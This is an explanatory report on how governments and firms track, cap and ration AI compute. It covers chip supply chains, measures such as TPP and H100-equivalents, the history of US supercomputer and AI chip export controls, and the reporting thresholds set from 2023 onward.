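# How states and firms track, cap and ration scarce AI compute

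## What AI compute is, who sells it, and how it is counted

AI compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run large AI models. Training means adjusting a model on large amounts of data until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both take a great deal of compute, and for several years buyers have wanted more of it than chipmakers could supply. Governments and firms have responded by tracking who holds AI chips, capping what some buyers may have, and deciding whom to serve first.

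The United States relies heavily on caps. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, restricts where the most powerful AI chips may go, mainly to keep them from Chinese companies. Cloud firms and chipmakers ration compute for commercial reasons, and some governments give compute to universities that could not otherwise afford it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest general case for treating compute as something a government can manage. It reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to 2023. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up most of the difference by buying more chips. More compute has fairly reliably produced more capable models,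 which is why a regulator might care about the quantity. The link is loose, though, because some specialised systems do impressive and possibly dangerous things with very little compute.

### From the designer to the data centre

The US company Nvidia designs the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, but TSMC manufactures it. TSMC is a Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chip fabrication at about 90%. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of them.

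The processor also needs memory close by, or it sits idle waiting for data. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, which consists of stacked memory chips. TSMC then places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC controls essentially all the capacity for this kind of packaging as well.

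The buyers at this stage are few too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (measured by value) in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for packaging, 80–85%, so the exact share is uncertain. The contrast with wafers matters more, because makers of phones and personal computers use the same wafers and an AI chip designer that runs short can outbid them. A designer short of packaging or memory has few other buyers to outbid and must wait for someone to build a new plant. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

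After packaging, many more companies handle the chips. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the rest, typically with eight H100s to a server. Most chips of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, go into racks of 72. Many servers go to what Nvidia calls "hyperscalers", which Epoch AI, based on Nvidia's earnings statements, takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta. Others go to smaller cloud companies, governments, universities and ordinary businesses. An official could in principle find out how many H100s exist by asking two companies, but would have to ask thousands to find out where they all are.

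Google designs the overall architecture of its own AI chip, the TPU, while the US chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, according to Epoch AI. Google long kept TPUs for its own data centres, where it used them itself or rented them out, but it has begun to supply them to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. Amazon also designs chips, called Trainium, mainly for its own data centres. In-house chips like these are harder for outsiders to count because they are not sold on the open market.

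### Buying, renting, and using someone else's model

A company that wants compute can buy chips and put them in its own building or in a colocation facility, where a landlord rents space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. It can also rent chips from a cloud operator and send them work over a network. Or it can pay for the output of a model that somebody else runs, usually at a price per token (a word or a fragment of one).

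Buying chips, renting them and using a hosted model are very different to track. A purchase across a border moves a physical object, with a shipper, a customs declaration and an address. A rented chip stays where it is, and the customer gets what lawyers call remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving any goods, software or technology. For years BIS advised that export rules did not cover this service because the provider shipped nothing. The customer of a hosted model is even further removed from the chip and has no say in what runs on it, and only the firm running the model can tell how much that customer uses.

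Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that most AI development took place on rented chips, and that only a handful of companies, such as Google, Meta and Amazon, were large enough to own the chips they used. The owner of a chip and its user are therefore often different companies, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates use separately from ownership. Nvidia even sells chips to cloud companies and then rents some of them back. A regulator counting by owner and another counting by user could both count correctly and still produce quite different lists of who has the most compute.

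An authority can simply keep such a list, or use it to cap or allocate compute. A US executive order of 2023 required companies to report the location and computing power of large clusters of AI chips, but did not limit their size. A cap limits how much a given buyer or country can get, sometimes to nothing. Allocation means choosing who gets scarce capacity, as public programmes in the United States and Britain do when they reserve compute for researchers, and as a cloud company does when it fills one customer's order before another's. Sastry and colleagues divide the subject a little differently, into visibility, allocation and enforcement, and admit that their categories overlap. In practice, counting comes first, because nobody can enforce a cap on a quantity that nobody has measured, and a queue for chips is hard to run fairly without knowing what each person in it already has.

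### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP/s, the number of such operations done each second, measures the speed of a machine. People often confuse the two, partly because the names are so alike.

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A single H100 would need about 3,200 years to do that many. A cluster of 20,000, like one Amazon's cloud business had announced at the time, would need about two months. Both estimates assume that every chip runs at peak speed throughout, which never happens, so the real times are longer.

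The 989 trillion figure is "dense", meaning the chip processes every number it receives. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Anyone comparing chips has to check which figure is given.

Bit length causes a similar problem. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and AI models tolerate them well, so a chip's advertised speed depends heavily on the length chosen. US export rules deal with this through a unit called total processing performance, or TPP: a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. For the H100:

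989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The operations per second are multiplied by the bit length so that both give practically the same result.

A regulator can then add up the TPP of all the chips in a building. The US rule of November 2026 on rented compute has a threshold of 12 million TPP, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

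The Vanguard USA (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, puts the figure at about 750 H100s or H200s. Nvidia's chief executive implied an average price of about $25,000 for this generation of chips, so 750 would cost around $19 million, a major purchase for a university but a small one for a large AI company.

TPP does not account for memory. The H200 and the H100 therefore have the same TPP, even though the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, which makes it a better chip for many purposes.

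Researchers who want a number that people can picture tend to state compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak dense speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The ratio for Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch notes that using TPP instead would seldom change the ratios much, since speed usually doubles when bit length halves. But a chip that was no faster at 8 bits than at 16 would count as half as many H100-equivalents by Epoch's method as by TPP.

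On this measure, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is about 1/20,000 of that total.

### Why chips can be counted, and where the count goes wrong

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and very few firms make it. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip busy with one customer's work is also unavailable to other customers. Once someone publishes an algorithm, however, anyone can easily copy it, and many people can use it at the same time. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Skill is even harder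 to quantify, and a free society has good reasons not to track scientists the way it tracks machinery.

This comparison seems right, but it doesn't show that chips are easy to count, and how easily they can be detected depends on the size of the cluster. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, an industrial load that a power company and a planning office would both know about. Using their figure of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, 750 H100s draw about one megawatt, and many ordinary data centres use far more than that. Power use and satellite images can help find the largest clusters, but for a holding near the 12 million TPP line, an inspector would need sales records, customer records or a visit.

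Sales records become less reliable for tracking chips as soon as the chips change hands. The manufacturer knows its first customer and perhaps the second. If that customer resells the servers, or a buyer splits its orders into many small lots, the paper trail gets longer and each document covers less. When controlled chips end up with someone not permitted to have them, this is called diversion.

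Even an honest industry-wide count of AI chips is approximate. Epoch estimates Nvidia's shipments from revenue and average prices, and in late 2025 it could check its estimate against figures from Nvidia's chief executive. Epoch's model gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips outside China, while Nvidia claimed 3 million. The 15% gap is reasonable for this kind of estimate, but it amounts to about 460,000 chips, more than 600 times the US threshold of 750. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia numbers and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium, and a count built around Nvidia will become less reliable as other designs take a larger share.

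Another weakness is that Epoch adds up the chips companies have sold without explicitly deducting those that have since worn out or been switched off. Epoch argues that sales have grown so fast that old chips hardly matter. This is reasonable for a world total, but less so for estimates of a single buyer's compute, because that buyer may rely on chips that others consider obsolete.

Real jobs run slower than the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet. Better algorithms also get the same performance out of less compute, so a fixed cap lets developers build more capable models every year. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments would have to revise their thresholds periodically, and that developers may learn to split a training run across many sites, which would weaken the assumption that serious AI work needs one very large building. Chip counts are still useful, but they are much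 better evidence of who could train a leading model than of who has done so, or of what a small group might manage with a modest number of chips.

### The vocabulary of export control

Most of the hard caps on AI compute so far have been export controls. These work mainly through export licences, which a seller needs from the government before shipping a controlled item. US rules apply to the first shipment abroad, to re-export from one foreign country to another, and to a transfer between parties inside a foreign country. They identify controlled items by code. AI chips fall under 3A090, which BIS rewrote in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

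A licence can serve as both a count and a cap. Under the regulations in force in August 2026, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, an applicant for a licence for the strongest AI chips had to state the chips' total TPP and attach a purchase order. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on the order.

Whether a seller needs a licence can depend on the end user (the organisation that will use the goods) and the end use (what that organisation will do with them), as well as on the item and the country. A chip might not need a licence if it is going to a hospital, but need one if the buyer plans to design missiles with it. Controls on end use normally depend on the seller's "knowledge", so sellers have to ask questions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the new rule, a data centre's failure to give enough information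 about its customers is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. These inquiries into who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

The BIS Entity List names organisations that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence, wherever those organisations are. Its drawback is that it identifies them by name, and people can register a new company faster than officials can investigate one.

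Headquarters-based rules avoid that difficulty because they depend on where a company or its ultimate parent is based. The most important locations here are the countries in Country Group D:5, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A Chinese company's European subsidiary counts as Chinese under these rules, even if it employs only Europeans and keeps its servers in Frankfurt. The drawback is that sellers have to do a lot of research into who owns their customers, and those customers may not want to help.

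BIS applied this test to AI chips in October 2023, when it required a licence to export advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly cover chips that a data centre elsewhere owned and rented to such a company.

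## Performance limits on exported computers, from the Cold War to 2023

Governments limited exports of fast computers for decades before AI chips existed. The older rules required a licence to export machines above a set speed, and they ran into several problems that recurred in the rules for AI chips.

### CoCom and the supercomputer

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), written for the US Congress, CoCom's members met regularly in Paris, kept a common list of controlled goods, and could block a sale by any member.

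Supercomputers were easy to control at first because few existed and American companies had made nearly all of them. By 1984 Japan was the other large producer. That year the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their sales to third countries, including non-communist ones that CoCom did not cover.

Export controls could not stop a Soviet visitor from using a supercomputer in a country such as Japan, so officials also worried about who had access to the machines at home. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), the record of a meeting of senior officials, mentions an international regime that already barred nationals of countries under CoCom embargo from using supercomputers. Japan had refused three dozen visa applications on those grounds, while American agencies were still trying to agree on a policy.

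The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) kept the security plan requirement for high performance computers exported to China, Russia and other countries of concern. Anyone applying to send such a computer there, or parts to upgrade one already in place, had to attach a written security plan signed by the organisation that would use the computer.

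CoCom ended in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, is much weaker. Its members share a control list and report their sales to each other, but each decides on its own licences, so one member may sell what another has refused to.

### A limit that kept moving

From 1991 to 2006, US officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They calculated the rating from a formula instead of testing the machine. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), cautioned in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher rating meant more raw speed in theory but did not show a machine's actual performance on a given task.

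In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2, which included much of Latin America and Asia, could buy machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS without one. Tier 3 held about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had separate limits for military and civilian buyers. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

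The limit for countries such as China and Russia rose as follows, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson and to GAO.

| Date | Level above which an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
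| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |

That is almost a thousandfold increase in ten years, or a doubling roughly every year. A National Academies panel had anticipated the need to keep raising the limit. In *Finding Common Ground* (1991), it called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. It wanted to keep controls, but with a limit that moved with the technology.

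In practice the limit moved with the technology, because officials set it just above the performance of computers that the industry expected to sell in large numbers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that the government chose the August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected to have a computer with eight ordinary processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, on general sale by early 2001. Officials believed that nobody could control exports of a product that factories made by the tens of thousands each month.

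This made the controls dependent on the industry's forecasts, which were not always right. The administration justified the rise to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies that the administration had listed as makers of such servers and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only one, Unisys, was producing them in May 2002. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make them. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

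The manufacturers' argument that the limits would hand sales to foreign rivals was also weak at times. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a September 1998 study, reports that US manufacturers had lost no sales to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries, and that those countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere. But the manufacturers were right about the trend. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, a Chinese army office would have needed an American licence for one of them.

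### Notices and visits

Some members of Congress worried about the repeated increases and about what happened to computers after they were sold. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe two cases. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading US licensing and installed them at Sarov, a nuclear weapons research site. After two years of negotiation, it agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In the other case, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence in 1997 to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. The computer was returned to the United States that November.

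Congress responded with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters now had to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The law also required officials to check on these computers after delivery. To raise the limit, the president had to report to Congress on whether other countries already sold such machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security.

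The visits were hard to carry out. China allowed none until 1998, when it signed an agreement with the United States, and critics described the later ones as erratic and incomplete. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 inspections were outstanding. Some were for computers no longer fast enough to control, a practical drawback of changing the limit every year. But the official also said Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced machines with possible military uses. GAO concluded in 2002 that the true users and uses of many exported computers were unknown.

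The president's August 2000 report to Congress covered 22 military uses of computers below the new limit, but a government-sponsored study listed 172. Of these 172, 47 ran on computers rated between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, a range that civilian buyers in China and Russia could now obtain freely. The study's researchers acknowledged that they did not know which countries could make good use of such machines, because US agencies had answered few of their requests for information. GAO had asked the Defense Department in 1998 to find out, but two years later the department still had not done so. Without that assessment, officials could not say how much harm a faster computer would do in the wrong hands.

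### Joining small machines into a large one

A buyer who couldn't get one fast computer could often buy several slower ones and link them into a cluster, using a network and shared software to divide up a single job. By May 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. GAO called the whole system "ineffective" for this reason. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in 2000 that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

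Agencies disagreed about how well a cluster could replace a single high performance computer. Officials at Los Alamos, another of the weapons laboratories, told GAO that building a cluster took less skill than running one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data around by hand. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster's capabilities were not comparable to those of a single high performance computer, but the State Department held that clusters had made control impossible. GAO noted in 2002 that countries of concern had struggled to build machines between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS on their own. So the limit was probably still causing them some trouble when the president raised it, although it could not stop a determined and skilled buyer.

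MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. In 1997 a group of officials, industry representatives and academics found that real performance differed from the rating by a factor of two. In January 2001 President Clinton said he would prefer to end the controls, since no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the 1998 act required it.

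Officials and outside experts considered several alternatives, including counting processors and restricting the network equipment that ties a cluster together. Critics of restricting network equipment said it was cheap and that other countries sold it too. Industry thought that only some of the most advanced networks, which were proprietary and needed the maker's support, could be controlled.

### The change of measure in 2006

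The measure that finally replaced MTOPS, adjusted peak performance, came from a Wassenaar agreement of December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT). For a computer with n processors,

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of 64-bit calculations per second, and W is a weight. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, have a weight of 0.9, and all others have a weight of 0.3. Government scientists had found that vector machines came much closer to their peak speed on the work that mattered for national security, and the weights roughly approximate that difference.

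The formula was simpler, but its treatment of clusters was odd. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) tells exporters to rate a cluster on an ordinary network such as Ethernet as if it consisted only of its fastest single machine. One of the guide's examples is a server with four AMD processors, each rated at 0.00156 WT:

4 × 0.00156 = 0.00624 WT

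A thousand of these servers joined by Ethernet would also rate 0.00624 WT. Another example is the Cray XT3, a supercomputer with processors of the same speed linked by Cray's own network, whose rating counts every processor:

4,096 × 0.00156 ≈ 6.4 WT

By this method, 1,024 of the servers would rate about a thousand times lower than the Cray, even though together they had exactly as many processors. The Cray's network was surely better, but not by a factor of a thousand.

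The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately focused on controlling specialised machines that only a few companies could make, and had stopped trying to control computers that anyone could assemble from common parts. To explain the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), it pointed to the Chinese clusters already on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) was critical again. The auditors could not find out why officials had picked 0.75 over the other levels they considered, because nobody had documented the steps. Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export since 2002, with extensive conditions, and under the new limit 28 of them could go to countries such as China without a licence. Commerce and Defense replied that an expert group had compared data from many sources.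 Defense added that listing every military use, as the law required, was impractical because there were so many and the technology changed so quickly. That may well be true, but GAO pointed out that the administration had not asked Congress to change the law.

The formula counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, and it gives a rating of zero to any processor that cannot do them. BIS had good reason for this in 2006. Nuclear weapons designers and other scientists need that precision, and counting calculations on shorter numbers had made cheap processors look better than they were. AI models, however, run mostly on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so a chip could be excellent for AI and still have a low rating.

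### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced controls designed for AI. It argued that China's government wanted AI models to help develop weapons and surveillance systems, and that it needed advanced chips to train them. The rule required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these tests:

- Its total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more, though BIS did not yet use that name.
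- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The second test covered how fast a chip could exchange data with others in a cluster. A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so developers split the training across hundreds or thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. If the links are slow, the chips spend more of their time waiting. BIS had in effect returned to the old idea of restricting the network, but it now limited the connections built into each chip, which buyers could not replace with cheap equipment from elsewhere.

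Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip at the time, was just over the first limit and exactly at the second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing only the links. The A800, which it produced for Chinese customers, kept the A100's full speed in AI calculations but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

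Good engineers could work around the H800's slower links, for instance by arranging the calculation so that the chips had less data to send. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), that cluster had the same capacity as 2,048 H100s.

BIS issued the 2022 rule without first publishing a proposal for comment, and companies complained that it was too sudden and too complicated. The agency answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). It clearly understood that quantity mattered, but its tests for an individual chip did not measure it.

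### TPP and performance density

The revised rule of October 2023 dropped the test of link speed. It kept the test of processing performance, now under the name TPP, and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating). For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the limits work like this:

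| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most restricted | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most restricted | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less restricted | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Less restricted | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

For a chip in the less restricted group, the exporter could notify BIS and then ship it unless the agency objected within 25 days. Congress had created a similar notice system for computers in 1997, with a shorter wait.

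Density matters because buyers can combine small chips. If TPP had been the only test, a designer could have offered a chip with a TPP of 1,700, well under the limit of 4,800, and a buyer could have used three in place of one A100. With the H100's technology, such a chip would need less than 90 square millimetres, about a ninth of the H100's area. Its density would be over 19, so the 2023 rule would restrict it as tightly as an H100. A chip with a lower density has to be much bigger to do the same work, so it costs more to make and usually uses more power.

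The table below applies both rules to Nvidia's chips, with the H100 included for comparison. The densities are based on assumed die areas of 826 square millimetres for the two A-series chips and 814 for the rest.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | To China under the 2022 rule | To China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
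| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under the limits in the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the threshold of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. The density is low because the chip has only about 15% of the H100's speed on a die of the same size.

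The new rule did not measure link speed or memory, so Nvidia did not have to cut either in the H20. The chip's links are as fast as the H100's, and it has more memory (96 gigabytes, compared with 80) and can read it about 20% faster. The faster memory helps with inference, where a chip often spends more time fetching the model from memory than calculating. The H20 is therefore quite good for running a large model, though poor for training one. Nvidia could sell it to Chinese companies without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began to require one.

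### Chips made abroad and buyers based abroad

These limits would achieve little if they covered only chips made in the United States, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to them. It covers a foreign-made item if three things are true:

1. The item is of a kind that the rule names, such as an advanced AI chip.
2. Someone made it directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment itself comes from such technology or software.
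3. It is going to a country or a company that the rule names.

Practically every advanced chip in the world meets the second condition, because all the leading foundries use American machines or design software at some stage. BIS used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and wrote one for AI chips in October 2022.

A company that buys components from several suppliers may not know whether any of those components is a "direct product" in this sense. BIS therefore published a model certificate that each supplier can pass down the chain, and in 2023 it added red flags to help companies recognise such products. Some commenters on the 2022 rule expected small firms, and even large foreign ones, to give up legitimate sales because they could not be sure what was allowed. BIS did not accept that only a few specialists could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations.

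In 2023 BIS also extended the licence requirement for AI chips beyond China to many countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, to stop chips from reaching China through them. For most of these countries it promised to approve applications unless there was a reason not to. The headquarters test excluded the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies from this promise. A local company that owned a data centre in Kazakhstan could therefore expect a licence, but a Chinese owner could not.

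### Memory and foundries

From late 2024, BIS restricted two of the things that Chinese designers would need to make their own AI chips instead of buying them. The first was high-bandwidth memory. A December 2024 rule required a licence to send it to China if it could deliver more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to BIS, all high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded that limit. The foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to the two South Korean makers, SK Hynix and Samsung.

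The memory rule did not cover stacks already packaged with a processor. Those counted as part of the AI chip, and the separate limits on AI chips did not depend on memory. SK Hynix and Samsung could no longer sell the stacks to a Chinese chipmaker, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its 96 gigabytes of memory.

The second thing was access to a foreign foundry. In late 2024 news outlets reported that processor dies TSMC made for another Chinese customer had ended up in Huawei's AI chips. The customer denied doing business with Huawei. Whatever happened in that case, a foundry can't easily tell how powerful a finished chip will be, because it sees the design for one die, and the chip's performance depends on how many dies somebody later puts in the package.

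BIS dealt with this in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. Foundries now had to presume that any processor made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process was a restricted AI chip. A foundry could set the presumption aside if the designer was on a list of approved companies, or if a trusted packaging company attested that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (tiny switches). The A100 has about 54 billion and the H100 80 billion. A transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but a packaging company can estimate it without knowing what the chip is for.

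### What a limit on each chip leaves open

None of these tests depends on how many chips a buyer already has. Under the 2023 rule, a Chinese company could buy its ten-thousandth H20 on the same terms as its first. By TPP, about 6.7 H20s equal one H100, so 10,000 H20s, at nearly 24 million TPP in total, equal about 1,500 H100s. The rule also did not restrict any chip below 1,600 TPP, whatever its performance density.

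A buyer who accumulates weaker chips needs more servers, buildings and electricity for the same work, and a training job split over more chips loses more time to communication. People at Los Alamos found clusters harder to run than to build, but large AI companies now routinely run clusters of thousands of chips, so skill is less of an obstacle than it was in 2000. A limit on each chip makes compute more expensive for China, perhaps much more expensive, and how much China ends up with then depends largely on how much it is willing to spend.

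The 2022 rule did contain one test based on the combined performance of many chips. It restricted exports for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", which it defined as a system able to do 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). This was closer to a limit on total computing power, but it measured speed on 64-bit and 32-bit numbers, while AI mostly uses shorter ones. It also generally relied on the exporter knowing what the buyer meant to build, and a seller who filled one of several orders for a project might see nothing unusual. To limit the total directly, BIS would have had to set a quantity for each buyer or country and count what had already gone there, which it first tried in January 2025.

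## Reporting thresholds and customer identification, 2023 to 2026

Before BIS tried to cap the total compute a buyer or country could have, the US government tried to find out who had the most and what they were doing with it. In 2023 it introduced reporting thresholds, amounts of compute above which a developer or operator must tell a government what it has or does. It also planned to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws with their own thresholds. None of these measures limits how many chips a company may buy.

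### Training runs and clusters

A training-run threshold applies to the total FLOP used to train a model, while a cluster threshold applies to the FLOP/s that a group of connected machines could perform at full speed, even when idle. A cluster's operator can calculate this speed from the chip order before the building is finished. Outsiders find it harder to calculate the total for a training run, because it depends on how long the run lasts and how close the chips get to their peak speed.

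President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. A cluster counted only if its machines were all in one data centre and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order also directed Commerce to revise these figures regularly.

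A developer above the threshold had to report its current and planned training, and who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). It also had to describe its security measures and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. The owner of a large cluster had to report its location and computing power.

The order did not give a bit length for the cluster threshold, which makes it surprisingly vague. At the H100's dense speed on 16-bit numbers,

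10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

At 8-bit precision, about 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold, or about 25,000 using Nvidia's doubled figure for calculations that skip zeros. A company with 60,000 H100s in one building could have argued that it was either above or below the threshold.

### The federal proposals and the revoked order

BIS began in January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) bases the proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether US industry can support national defence. BIS argued that makers of military equipment would come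 to depend on large AI models, so the government needed to know who was building the models and how reliable they were. It promised to keep the reports confidential.

Under the proposal, any company organised under US law, including its foreign branches, would have had to notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. This would have made it easier for BIS to keep track of a developer between two large training runs.

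BIS also proposed a new definition of a cluster. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2024), the machines would no longer have to be in one data centre, but their links would have to exceed 300 gigabits per second instead of 100. Two neighbouring buildings with a fast connection could therefore count as one cluster, but one with 200-gigabit links, which the order covered, would not. The definition excluded the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise, but it still gave no bit length.

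BIS expected the rule to affect zero to 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

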